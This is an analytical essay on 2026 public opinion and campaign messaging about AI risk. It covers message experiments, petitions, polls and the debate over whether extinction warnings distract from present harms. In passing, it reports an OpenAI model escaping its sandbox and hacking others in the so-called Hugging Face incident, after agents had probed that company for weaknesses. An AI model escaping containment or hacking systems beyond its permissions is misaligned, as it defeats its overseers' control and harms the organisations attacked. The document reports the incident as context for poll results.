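The Lab also looked at what distinguishes people who act from people who are only concerned. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Seeing the harm as happening now and being concerned for other people also seemed to matter. This could explain why extinction did badly, because readers have no one to be angry with over a disaster that nobody has caused yet. With data centres, they can be angry with the owners who have applied for planning permission.

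The link between anger and action is a correlation, since the Lab could hardly have assigned people's emotions at random. People who already distrust technology companies may be both angrier and more willing to sign. A researcher could better test whether anger leads to action by comparing two versions of the same extinction warning, one about an accident that nobody intended and one about named companies that carry on despite their own warnings. If the second version produced more anger and more signatures, extinction warnings might be able to move more people to act than the ranking implies.

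In a study by the psychologist Stefan Leach and colleagues, which Waldron summarised for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, moral outrage predicted how widely petitions spread on social media but not how many signatures they received. Leach thinks that identifying with a cause and believing that one can make a difference are crucial to collective action, and that both may be at a disadvantage online. An angry petition about AI could therefore spread widely without getting many signatures.

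The best evidence on this comes from another trial by the Social Change Lab. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, randomly assigned 3,493 UK adults to read one of five kinds of message or an unrelated text. They wrote more than 30 versions of each kind, a clear improvement on three messages per theme, so the result doesn't depend on a single wording. Afterwards, participants could click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of parliament.

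Only messages showing that protest works, with examples such as a hospital department that campaigners had kept open, increased click-throughs, by 2 percentage points compared with the unrelated text. Yet these messages changed attitudes towards protest rights the least of the five kinds. Messages about companies using the courts to stop protests changed attitudes towards the current restrictions the most, mainly by making people angry, but did not produce significantly more clicks. Campaigners' most common warning, that a basic right is under threat, improved attitudes but made people no more willing to act than the unrelated text did.

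The 2-point increase is small and somewhat uncertain. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 580 people, and chance could easily produce a 2-point difference unless very few people in the control group clicked. Ostarek and colleagues also estimate that two beliefs account for 63% of these messages' effect on willingness to act: that protest can make a difference, and that the new laws could affect the reader personally. As with vividness in Ward's experiment, they didn't assign those beliefs at random.

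Still, as in the climate experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, the best message depended on which outcome was measured. A similar test on AI could compare a plain warning about extinction with the same warning followed by an example of a campaign that had changed a law. Environmental campaigners have many such examples, while campaigners on extinction have few. This gap, rather than the harms themselves, may explain some of the difference between the two harms in the Lab's AI trial.

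### Marches and petitions outside surveys

The LessWrong post argues that real protests match the Lab's ranking. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. By the post's count, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres.

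The contrast is real, but it is a poor way to compare the two harms. Travelling to a march takes a day, far longer than the minute it takes to sign a petition. The people in Pennsylvania could also stop one building through one local decision, whereas no council can vote to prevent human extinction. The march was not only about extinction either. *One year of PauseAI UK* lists Pull the Plug, which focuses on the existing harms of AI, among the group's fellow organisers. Some of the 300 may have come because of those harms, so the turnout for extinction alone may have been even smaller, and it is impossible to count.

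A British petition shows how quickly environmental concerns can attract signatures. On 26 October 2026, the parliamentary petitions website published Robert Pownall's *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*. In it, Pownall asks the government to examine the centres' effects on wildlife, water, energy and local communities. The petition passed 10,000 signatures, the threshold for a government response, within three days. It had 28,882 in less than six weeks, still well short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

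Signature counts depend heavily on who promotes a petition. An organiser with a large mailing list can collect 10,000 names in a weekend for a cause that would otherwise get 50. Many signatories probably care more about wildlife than about AI, and would have signed a similar petition about warehouses. To compare harms fairly, a campaign group could write two petitions with the same demand, one citing environmental harm and the other the risk of extinction, and send each to a random half of its list.

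Extinction warnings may work better on politicians. According to the LessWrong post, ControlAI, a campaign group that had a team of three, used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. Nobody tested what the same team would have achieved with a different message, and politicians give up little by signing a statement. But a member of parliament who hears the argument in a meeting has time to raise objections and get answers, unlike someone reading one of 18 short messages.

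## What Americans told pollsters in 2026

In September 2026, almost three quarters of Americans told a pollster they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, even though warnings about extinction came last in both message tests. These results are compatible, because someone can worry about extinction and still find a message about jobs more compelling. In the 2026 polls, the number of people who said they were worried about each danger depended heavily on what pollsters asked.

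### Human survival, human control and jobs

Quinnipiac University asked Americans by telephone, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Roser takes the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is true only in a weak sense, because the question contains both "could" and "potentially", and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may still be somewhat concerned.

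The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These answers add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). People who answered "almost certain" may have meant that AI will destroy humanity or only that it could.

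CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will "act on their own to harm people". That wording includes harms far smaller than extinction, such as an AI agent injuring one person.

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Most also wanted the government to minimise environmental harm. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

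In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question asked which danger worried people more but not how much more, so the result doesn't support the conclusion of Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, that Americans are "much more worried" about human misuse. The question also doesn't separate present harms from catastrophe, since a terrorist who designs a virus with AI would count as human misuse.

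Worries about everyday life were also common. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May, 69% of adults thought AI would weaken the bonds between people. It also reports that 64% chose a statement that AI would undermine our sense of purpose over one that it would help us find greater purpose.

The polls measured concern about AI and support for policies, but not how AI ranks against other issues. AP-NORC, for example, asked how important several AI policy goals are, but not whether AI matters more than rent or health care. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. The later warnings may have raised its rank, but a high importance rating for keeping AI under human control can't show that they did.

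### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group that favours regulation of advanced AI, although it describes its research as independent. On 10 and 11 June it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. Its paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight ways of asking about federal oversight.

| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
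|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
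| National-security testing by the government | 59% | 23% |

Every version had majority support, which is good evidence that the majority does not depend on one favourable wording. The proposals themselves also differ, so the 19-point range is not purely an effect of wording. For example, someone may want safety tests without wanting the government to run them.

The institute's two questions about local data centres are a cleaner comparison. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no rules for AI, 57% preferred to ban them, but support for a ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety rules. Those rules included both protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers, so the result doesn't show which made data centres more acceptable.

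Support for stopping AI development depends on the alternative in a similar way, as the next table shows.

| Poll | Choice | Share who wanted to stop or pause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other answers | 30% |
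| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose to slow AI development, so many people who would choose a pause over carrying on may want something in between. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it. A campaigner could accurately cite the AI Policy Institute's 63%, and a company could accurately cite its 21%.

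Even the 21% is hard to reconcile with another result from the same survey, in which 82% agreed that companies should avoid building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The two proposals are similar, though the ban would apply sooner because it would have stopped any system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. The agree-or-disagree question offered no competing policy, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

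Questions about regulation in general show a similar range. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gave people a choice between two approaches, and 59% preferred strict regulation because of AI's risks while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The word "strict" may put off people who would accept a safety standard.

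### Five surveys compared

Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random. All found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap varied. In a March poll by Quinnipiac, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good. Gallup offered "equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer, which 52% chose, and only 9% expected more good. A company could cite the 34% and a critic the 9%, even though the two polls may reflect similar public opinion.

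The change over time is harder to interpret. In Pew's surveys, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021, and by more than five to one in June 2026. But in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and first gave a definition that mentioned recognising speech and pictures, which may have made AI sound rather harmless.

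In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the use of AI "in daily life", up from 50% a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). That rise is too small to distinguish from chance. Because the question is about daily life, someone who likes using a chatbot but fears that AI could cause human extinction might well say she is excited.

Which age group is most worried also depends on the poll. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. But in AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of development than people aged 60 or older. Gallup also found negative views especially common among adults under 30, 47% of whom thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

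The differences in sampling may matter more than the differences in the questions. AP-NORC and Gallup recruited people at random, while the institute used opt-in panels, and young people who join those panels may be unusually comfortable with technology.

### The reported fall in concern about loss of control

The Seismic Foundation has reportedly found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%. Such a fall would be hard to reconcile with the polls of autumn 2026. No published source appears to identify the two surveys behind the figures, so nobody can check whether they asked the same question. The fall should not count as evidence of a trend until somebody publishes both questions.

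The foundation's own researchers, Trippenbach and colleagues, gave a different account in November 2025, writing that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. They cited a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's survey of five countries in 2025. Those surveys covered different populations, so they don't establish a trend either. The researchers also cited a poll that suggests a decline in concern about AI's harms.

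Reporting choices alone can produce a difference as large as the supposed fall. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 Americans how concerned they were about "loss of human oversight in AI use". Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* gives the total as 85%, but the same answers support three quite different headlines:

- At least somewhat concerned: 31.1 + 26.8 + 27.4 ≈ 85%
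- Very or extremely concerned: 31.1 + 26.8 ≈ 58%
- Extremely concerned: about 31%

Verasight's scale probably raised the total as well, because it offered three degrees of concern and only one answer for people who were not concerned. Quinnipiac offered two answers for each group. If a pollster reported everyone who was concerned about survival one year (73%) and only those who were very concerned the next (38%), concern would seem to fall by 35 points even if no one had changed their mind.

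"Loss of human oversight" is also a broader worry than loss of control over a powerful AI system. A bank that lets software refuse loans without human review has lost some oversight, but it can still switch the software off.

Another problem with the AI Policy Institute's figure of 84% is that it is the share of voters who agreed with two claims at once, that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. A voter who thought the risk was small but still worth a law could not answer accurately. To track concern about loss of control, a pollster would have to repeat one question for several years, with the same answer options and the same kind of sample.

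### Warnings and incidents before the autumn polls

In April, the AI company Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to a vetted group because it could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. During the summer, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and hacked others, an incident that Engagious described to its focus groups. Engagious (2026) identifies it as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. On 16 September, the day Politico released its poll, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the hack.

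At about the same time, company leaders were issuing warnings about advanced AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Data centres had also become an issue in the midterm elections.

Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier result for the survival question, so it can't show whether these events caused the high totals in September. The release does report that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, so the events did not noticeably worsen this view. By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid increase in concern, based on a poll from 18 to 21 September. Both findings could be right if the hack made people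 more afraid of AI in general but not of the chatbot they use at work.

Even a clear rise in concern would not show whether the hack itself or the way people heard about it had changed opinion. Almost all Americans learned about the hack from reports, which could call it a case of rogue AI, a security failure or a publicity stunt, and they heard the facts, these descriptions and politicians' reactions at the same time.

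Warnings from company leaders also mix information with framing, and people disagreed about whether the leaders were sincere. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so people may take these leaders' fears seriously without trusting them.

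Politics may also have affected how people reacted to the news. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Yet AP-NORC found similar support in both parties for keeping AI under human control. Republicans may have followed Trump in playing down the danger while still wanting people to control AI.

Researchers could learn more from a poll that was already under way when the news broke. Comparing people who answered just before with people who answered just after would keep slower changes in opinion from affecting the result, provided the two groups were otherwise alike. To separate the effect of the hack from the effect of how it was described, a pollster could randomly assign people who hadn't heard of it to read that an AI system had "gone rogue", that a company had failed to secure its software, or nothing about it.

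### Whether the same people hold both concerns

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody". He may be typical. AP-NORC found that about 80% of Americans wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and about 80% wanted it to prioritise human control.

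These totals mean that between 60% and 80% of people gave high priority to both workers and human control. At least 60% must have chosen both because 20% left out each one, so at most 40% left out one or both. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so a large overlap doesn't by itself show that people who care about one are more likely to care about the other.

Totals for strong concern guarantee much less overlap. Quinnipiac found that 38% of respondents were very concerned about human survival. If, hypothetically, 50% of all respondents were very concerned about jobs, that group might include everyone in the 38% or none of them.

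A cross-tabulation, which counts how many people gave each combination of answers, would settle this. Pollsters often break results down by party and age, but none appears to have published a cross-tabulation of concern about present harms and catastrophe from a 2026 poll. The closest evidence is in *Study Report* by Travis M., which describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems, including job losses, misinformation, biased software and superintelligence, defined as AI that outperforms people in essentially all domains.

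People who were more concerned about one problem tended to be more concerned about each of the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table shows how much two yes-or-no answers would overlap at that correlation.

| Share with each concern | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap if unrelated | Overlap if correlated at 0.48 | Largest possible overlap |
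|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% (AP-NORC) | 60% | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| 38% and 50% (second figure invented) | 0% | 19% | 31% | 38% |

In the second row, about four in five people who were very concerned about survival would also be very concerned about jobs. This is only an illustration, because 0.48 is the average for 120 pairs of concerns, and the figure for jobs and superintelligence may be higher or lower. Still, people who feared superintelligence were more likely than others to worry about jobs, so the public doesn't seem to divide into separate camps for each danger.

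Travis M. also reports that a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers, and treats this as further evidence of a general level of concern about AI. The finding adds little, because 16 questions that all correlated at 0.48 would produce a factor of about that size: (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 ≈ 51%.

The correlation may be partly due to how people answer surveys. All 16 questions used the same five-point scale, so somebody who tends to choose high numbers will seem worried about everything. Concern about AI systems suffering was much lower than the rest, yet it too was correlated with every other concern. That could reflect either this habit or a general unease about AI. Researchers could distinguish the two by also asking about a few worries unrelated to AI, such as crime or earthquakes. If concern about jobs was as strongly correlated with concern about earthquakes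 as with concern about superintelligence, the correlation would be weak evidence of a general unease about AI.

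## Whether near-term and long-term concerns compete

Americans who fear superintelligence also tend to worry more about job losses, so one person can hold both concerns. But the concerns could still compete for limited news coverage, parliamentary time and foundation funding. Evidence about individuals' worries therefore settles only part of the dispute over whether one concern distracts from the other.

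### How critics argue that extinction warnings distract

In June 2023, soon after AI scientists and company heads published their statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors also objected that such talk encourages countries to race one another and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate about rules.

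Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the case more bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, fake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They wrote that company labs use bad research to draw regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". After AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023, for example, the companies made only voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender called toothless. On this view, talking about extinction lets a company look responsible without accepting binding rules on the products it sells today.

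Bender still considers AI companies' warnings a distraction. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". *AI and the falling sky*, an academic paper, also argues that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms, and that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead the public debate on ethics.

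Hanna and Bender claim both that the danger is imaginary and that discussing it takes attention away from other problems. Time spent on an imaginary danger is wasted even if nobody neglects biased software as a result, but a real danger may justify some lost attention to other problems. Much of the dispute over distraction is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in 2026 makes loss of control harder to call imaginary, though hacking a company falls far short of killing everyone.

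### Replies to the critics

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge, answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100.

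An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, compared with the seven who died on *Challenger*. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside therefore needs to be extremely sure of being right, and Price doubts that the editors had the expertise to be that sure.

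One objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything if somebody could imagine a bad enough outcome. Price replies that the problem doesn't arise with AI, because the probabilities people give for a disaster are far from tiny.

Price makes a good case against dismissing extinction, but discussing it could still draw attention away from present harms, just as a hospital that is right to prepare for a rare epidemic may take nurses from a busy ward to do it. He answers that the same regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk, so splitting into camps is inefficient. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly argue that work on AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* is sceptical of the extinction threat, but it also argues that dealing with present concerns would counter longer-term dangers. If all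 three are right, the two camps could support some of the same policies for different reasons.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that worries about AI usually reinforce each other, but he allows for some exceptions. If someone gives five reasons for concern, opponents may attack the weakest and ignore the other four. A fixed budget forces a choice between concerns, and some remedies that work today would fail with more capable systems. Otherwise, he thinks, a measure against one danger is mostly neutral or helpful in addressing the other.

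Swoboda and colleagues challenge the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For each effect that critics attribute to such talk, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from those harms. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fear. They also note that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. But AI executives have signed a statement warning that their technology might cause human extinction, so the comparison doesn't explain their behaviour, which could reflect either sincerity or marketing.

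They concede that there are some trade-offs. A developer worried about bias may work on cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to stop a system from pursuing its own goals. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so they are not neutral. But they set out each premise separately, so readers can reject one and still judge the others for themselves.

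Competition could occur in four places that need separate evidence: one person's worry, news coverage, legislators' time, and campaigners' money and alliances.

### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber's hypothesis of a finite pool of worry holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. A rival hypothesis holds that worry spreads, so someone frightened by one threat becomes more anxious about the rest. The best evidence on whether one person's worries compete is an experiment that makes one danger more frightening and then measures concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi did this with headlines and found no consistent fall in concern about present harms.

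Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on climate change, because recessions, the pandemic and wars each gave people something new to worry about. The evidence on recessions is mixed. *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011) reports that Google searches for "global warming" fell in American states where unemployment rose. But among 1,043 Americans interviewed in both 2008 and 2011, changes in belief about climate change had little to do with people's own finances or the local economy. *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021) suggests that the economy affects climate concern mainly among people in the labour force, who have more to lose than retired people when jobs disappear. This could reconcile the conflicting results.

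The pandemic was a more severe test. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) asked the same 1,858 Britons about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about its seriousness did not change significantly. Its rated seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. In a comparison of the two threats, 55% chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19. For Britain, the two were nearly level, at 42% and 43%.

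This is good evidence against a large fall, with two reservations. First, people can consider a problem serious without worrying about it. Second, school strikes, protests and the Australian wildfires also happened between the surveys, and they may have raised concern about the climate while the virus was lowering it.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues asked people in the United States, Italy and China directly about their worries. As worry about COVID-19 rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses and found that when a person became more worried about the virus, their worry about the climate tended to rise too. A bad month at work or an anxious mood could raise both, so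 the link doesn't prove that one worry caused the other. Still, if people had a finite pool of worry, their worry about the climate should have fallen.

The same seems to be true in a war. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly concerned about suffering bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years, compared with 44% of those the war had affected relatively little. The group in between was the least concerned, at 40%, so concern didn't rise steadily with hardship. The most affected group had chosen 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and people who give the most extreme answer to one question may do the same on the next. There was also no pre-war survey for comparison.

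Support for policy may be easier to displace than worry is. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policy, compared with a message about climate alone. But they also cite one by Rinscheid and Koos, who found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

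If worry about COVID-19 did not crowd out worry about climate change, a separate problem, one worry about AI seems even less likely to crowd out another. Lost jobs and human extinction would both come from AI, so someone who reads that it is powerful enough to kill everyone has a new reason to think it could take over an office job.

### Attention and news coverage

Attention to climate change fell sharply during the pandemic, but worry about it did not. Some of the figures in the table come from Evensen and colleagues. The Facebook figure comes from *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022), which analysed all the links that Americans shared on the site. The last row comes from a Gallup poll that CU Boulder (2020) reports.

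| Measure | Outcome | Change during the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Britons' ratings of the seriousness of climate change | Concern | No significant change on three of four questions |
| British tweets containing "climate" | Attention | From 0.145% to 0.064% of all tweets |
| Americans' sharing of climate links on Facebook | Attention | Down 80% in spring 2020 |
| Americans who called climate change the country's most important problem | Salience | From 5% to 2% |

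The Gallup question allows only one problem to be the most important, so climate change could lose ground without anyone caring less about it.

Tweets about the pandemic were too few to explain the fall on Twitter just by displacing other tweets. Those containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the British total. If they had replaced tweets on every other subject evenly, the climate share would have fallen from 0.145% to about 0.143%. Even ten times as many tweets about the pandemic would have left it above 0.12%. The people who used to tweet about the climate must have switched to other subjects, or had fewer marches and speeches to tweet about.

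According to CU Boulder, the psychologist Kellen Mrkva and colleagues found that directing people's attention to a threat a few times, for a few seconds each, made it seem more severe. If so, a danger that drops out of the news for years could gradually come to seem less serious, even if worry holds up at first.

Sisco and colleagues also collected 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 got more attention, climate change and terrorism got less, but the economy and unemployment got more, presumably because the lockdowns were putting people out of work. Attention to extinction and biased software may likewise rise and fall together, because both are stories about AI. An editor who has just hired an AI reporter is likely to print more stories about both and fewer about other subjects.

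Researchers could test this by counting stories on each danger week by week and checking whether reports of bias or job losses become rarer when extinction is in the news. Neither Hanna and Bender nor Swoboda and colleagues cite such a count. Swoboda and colleagues do cite Google searches showing that interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as existential risk became prominent. This is slight evidence against distraction, but searches don't measure news coverage, and ChatGPT was raising interest in all AI topics at the time.

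### Legislators' time

Warnings about extinction could distract legislators even if they don't distract the public. Evidence of this would be a drop in hearings, bills and laws on present harms after legislators began discussing extinction, ideally compared with a legislature that heard few such warnings. The existing evidence consists of a handful of examples.

Most of the examples are evidence against the claim that warnings about future catastrophe distract from present harms. Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, at the height of the debate about extinction, also covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. In California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that politicians can deal with present harms while judging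 proposals about future ones on their merits.

The veto also suggests that concern about other risks can distract from catastrophic ones. Newsom rejected the bill, which aimed to prevent catastrophes, mainly because he worried it would burden California's AI companies, but also because it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that he thought might prove just as disruptive.

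The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings suit global dangers, just as climate summits deal with warming more than with local air pollution. Their reply is reasonable, but ministers who spend two days on extinction still have less time to discuss AI bias than they would at a broader meeting.

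People worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe sometimes have a stake in the same vote. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks they did so largely because they believed public opposition to it was genuine. A moratorium on state laws threatens rules about both deepfakes and catastrophe, so neither group had to give anything up to oppose it.

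### Campaigners' money and alliances

Money is the clearest case of a limited resource, since a grant can go to only one organisation. If extinction warnings diverted money from groups that work on present harms, those groups should have found it harder to raise funds after the spring of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave Hanna's own institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a rise from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Swoboda and colleagues also report that funders continued to support AI ethics organisations. Funding at least did not collapse suddenly, although the grants might have been even larger without the warnings, and foundations take months to change what they fund.

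Effects on alliances are harder to measure. Arvind Narayanan, who has given up the distraction argument, thinks the fear that one coalition of campaigners would weaken the other hasn't been borne out either. He says the two have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. Mowshowitz thinks the people who want to talk about extinction are the ones being hurt. In his view, they struggle to get a hearing because the Trump administration's dislike of AI ethics has made even the word "safety" suspect. Both men know the policy debate well, but these are impressions, which could be checked by counting joint letters or shared lobbying meetings.

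Campaigners also disagree about facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem. He gave the example of data centres' water use, which the two sides struggle to agree on. A campaign that leads with water use may attract many supporters but lose some of the experts it needs.

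### Competition from problems outside AI

Extinction warnings may face their strongest competition from concerns unrelated to AI. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with that year's statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

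| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The 36% is about 123 people, or 11% of everyone who took the survey. Many of them mentioned climate change, although the statement does not. One wrote that AI "resources should be diverted to climate change and social movements". The themes did not include a preference for dealing with AI's present harms, although some people who rejected the risk of extinction thought other risks from AI deserved attention. For this group, the main concerns competing with AI extinction risk were therefore climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

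The statement's wording probably raised the 36% figure, because it put AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, and a number of people objected specifically to that comparison. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war may still want strict rules for it. Rethink Priorities suggests testing messages with and without such comparisons, which would show whether they make a warning about AI more or less persuasive.

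People may also give a respectable reason for an opinion they hold on other grounds. Someone who finds the idea of extinction from AI silly can write "climate change is more urgent" without having compared the two. So the answers don't show that worry about the climate reduces worry about AI, and the pandemic studies suggest that it may not. The answers do suggest that a campaign on extinction will often have to explain why AI can't wait, since "other priorities" and "not yet" were the reasons people most often gave together.

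Among those who disagreed, people below the median age of only 30 were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43% against 28%). Rethink Priorities had not planned this comparison and the sample was not representative, so the gap needs confirming.

### Starting with present harms and moving on to catastrophe

If the concerns don't compete much, campaigners could combine them in one message. Engagious tried this in its focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. The script it recommends begins with problems people already recognise: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then describes the OpenAI model's escape, and only after that raises catastrophe, caused either by people misusing AI or by AI acting by itself. It ends with remedies, including a compulsory "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips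 and more say for citizens over data centres.

The familiar concerns came first and were meant to build credibility for introducing unfamiliar ones. Engagious found the result compelling for men and women of both ideologies, but it published no scores or participant numbers. It also reported no test of a different order, so starting with extinction might have worked as well or better.

Starting with present concerns may not have been enough by itself to make warnings of catastrophe convincing. Engagious had planned that order from the outset, yet conservatives doubted the warnings until the August script added a real incident, so the incident may explain most of the change. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to hear present harms first, catastrophe first, or only one of the two, with and without the incident.

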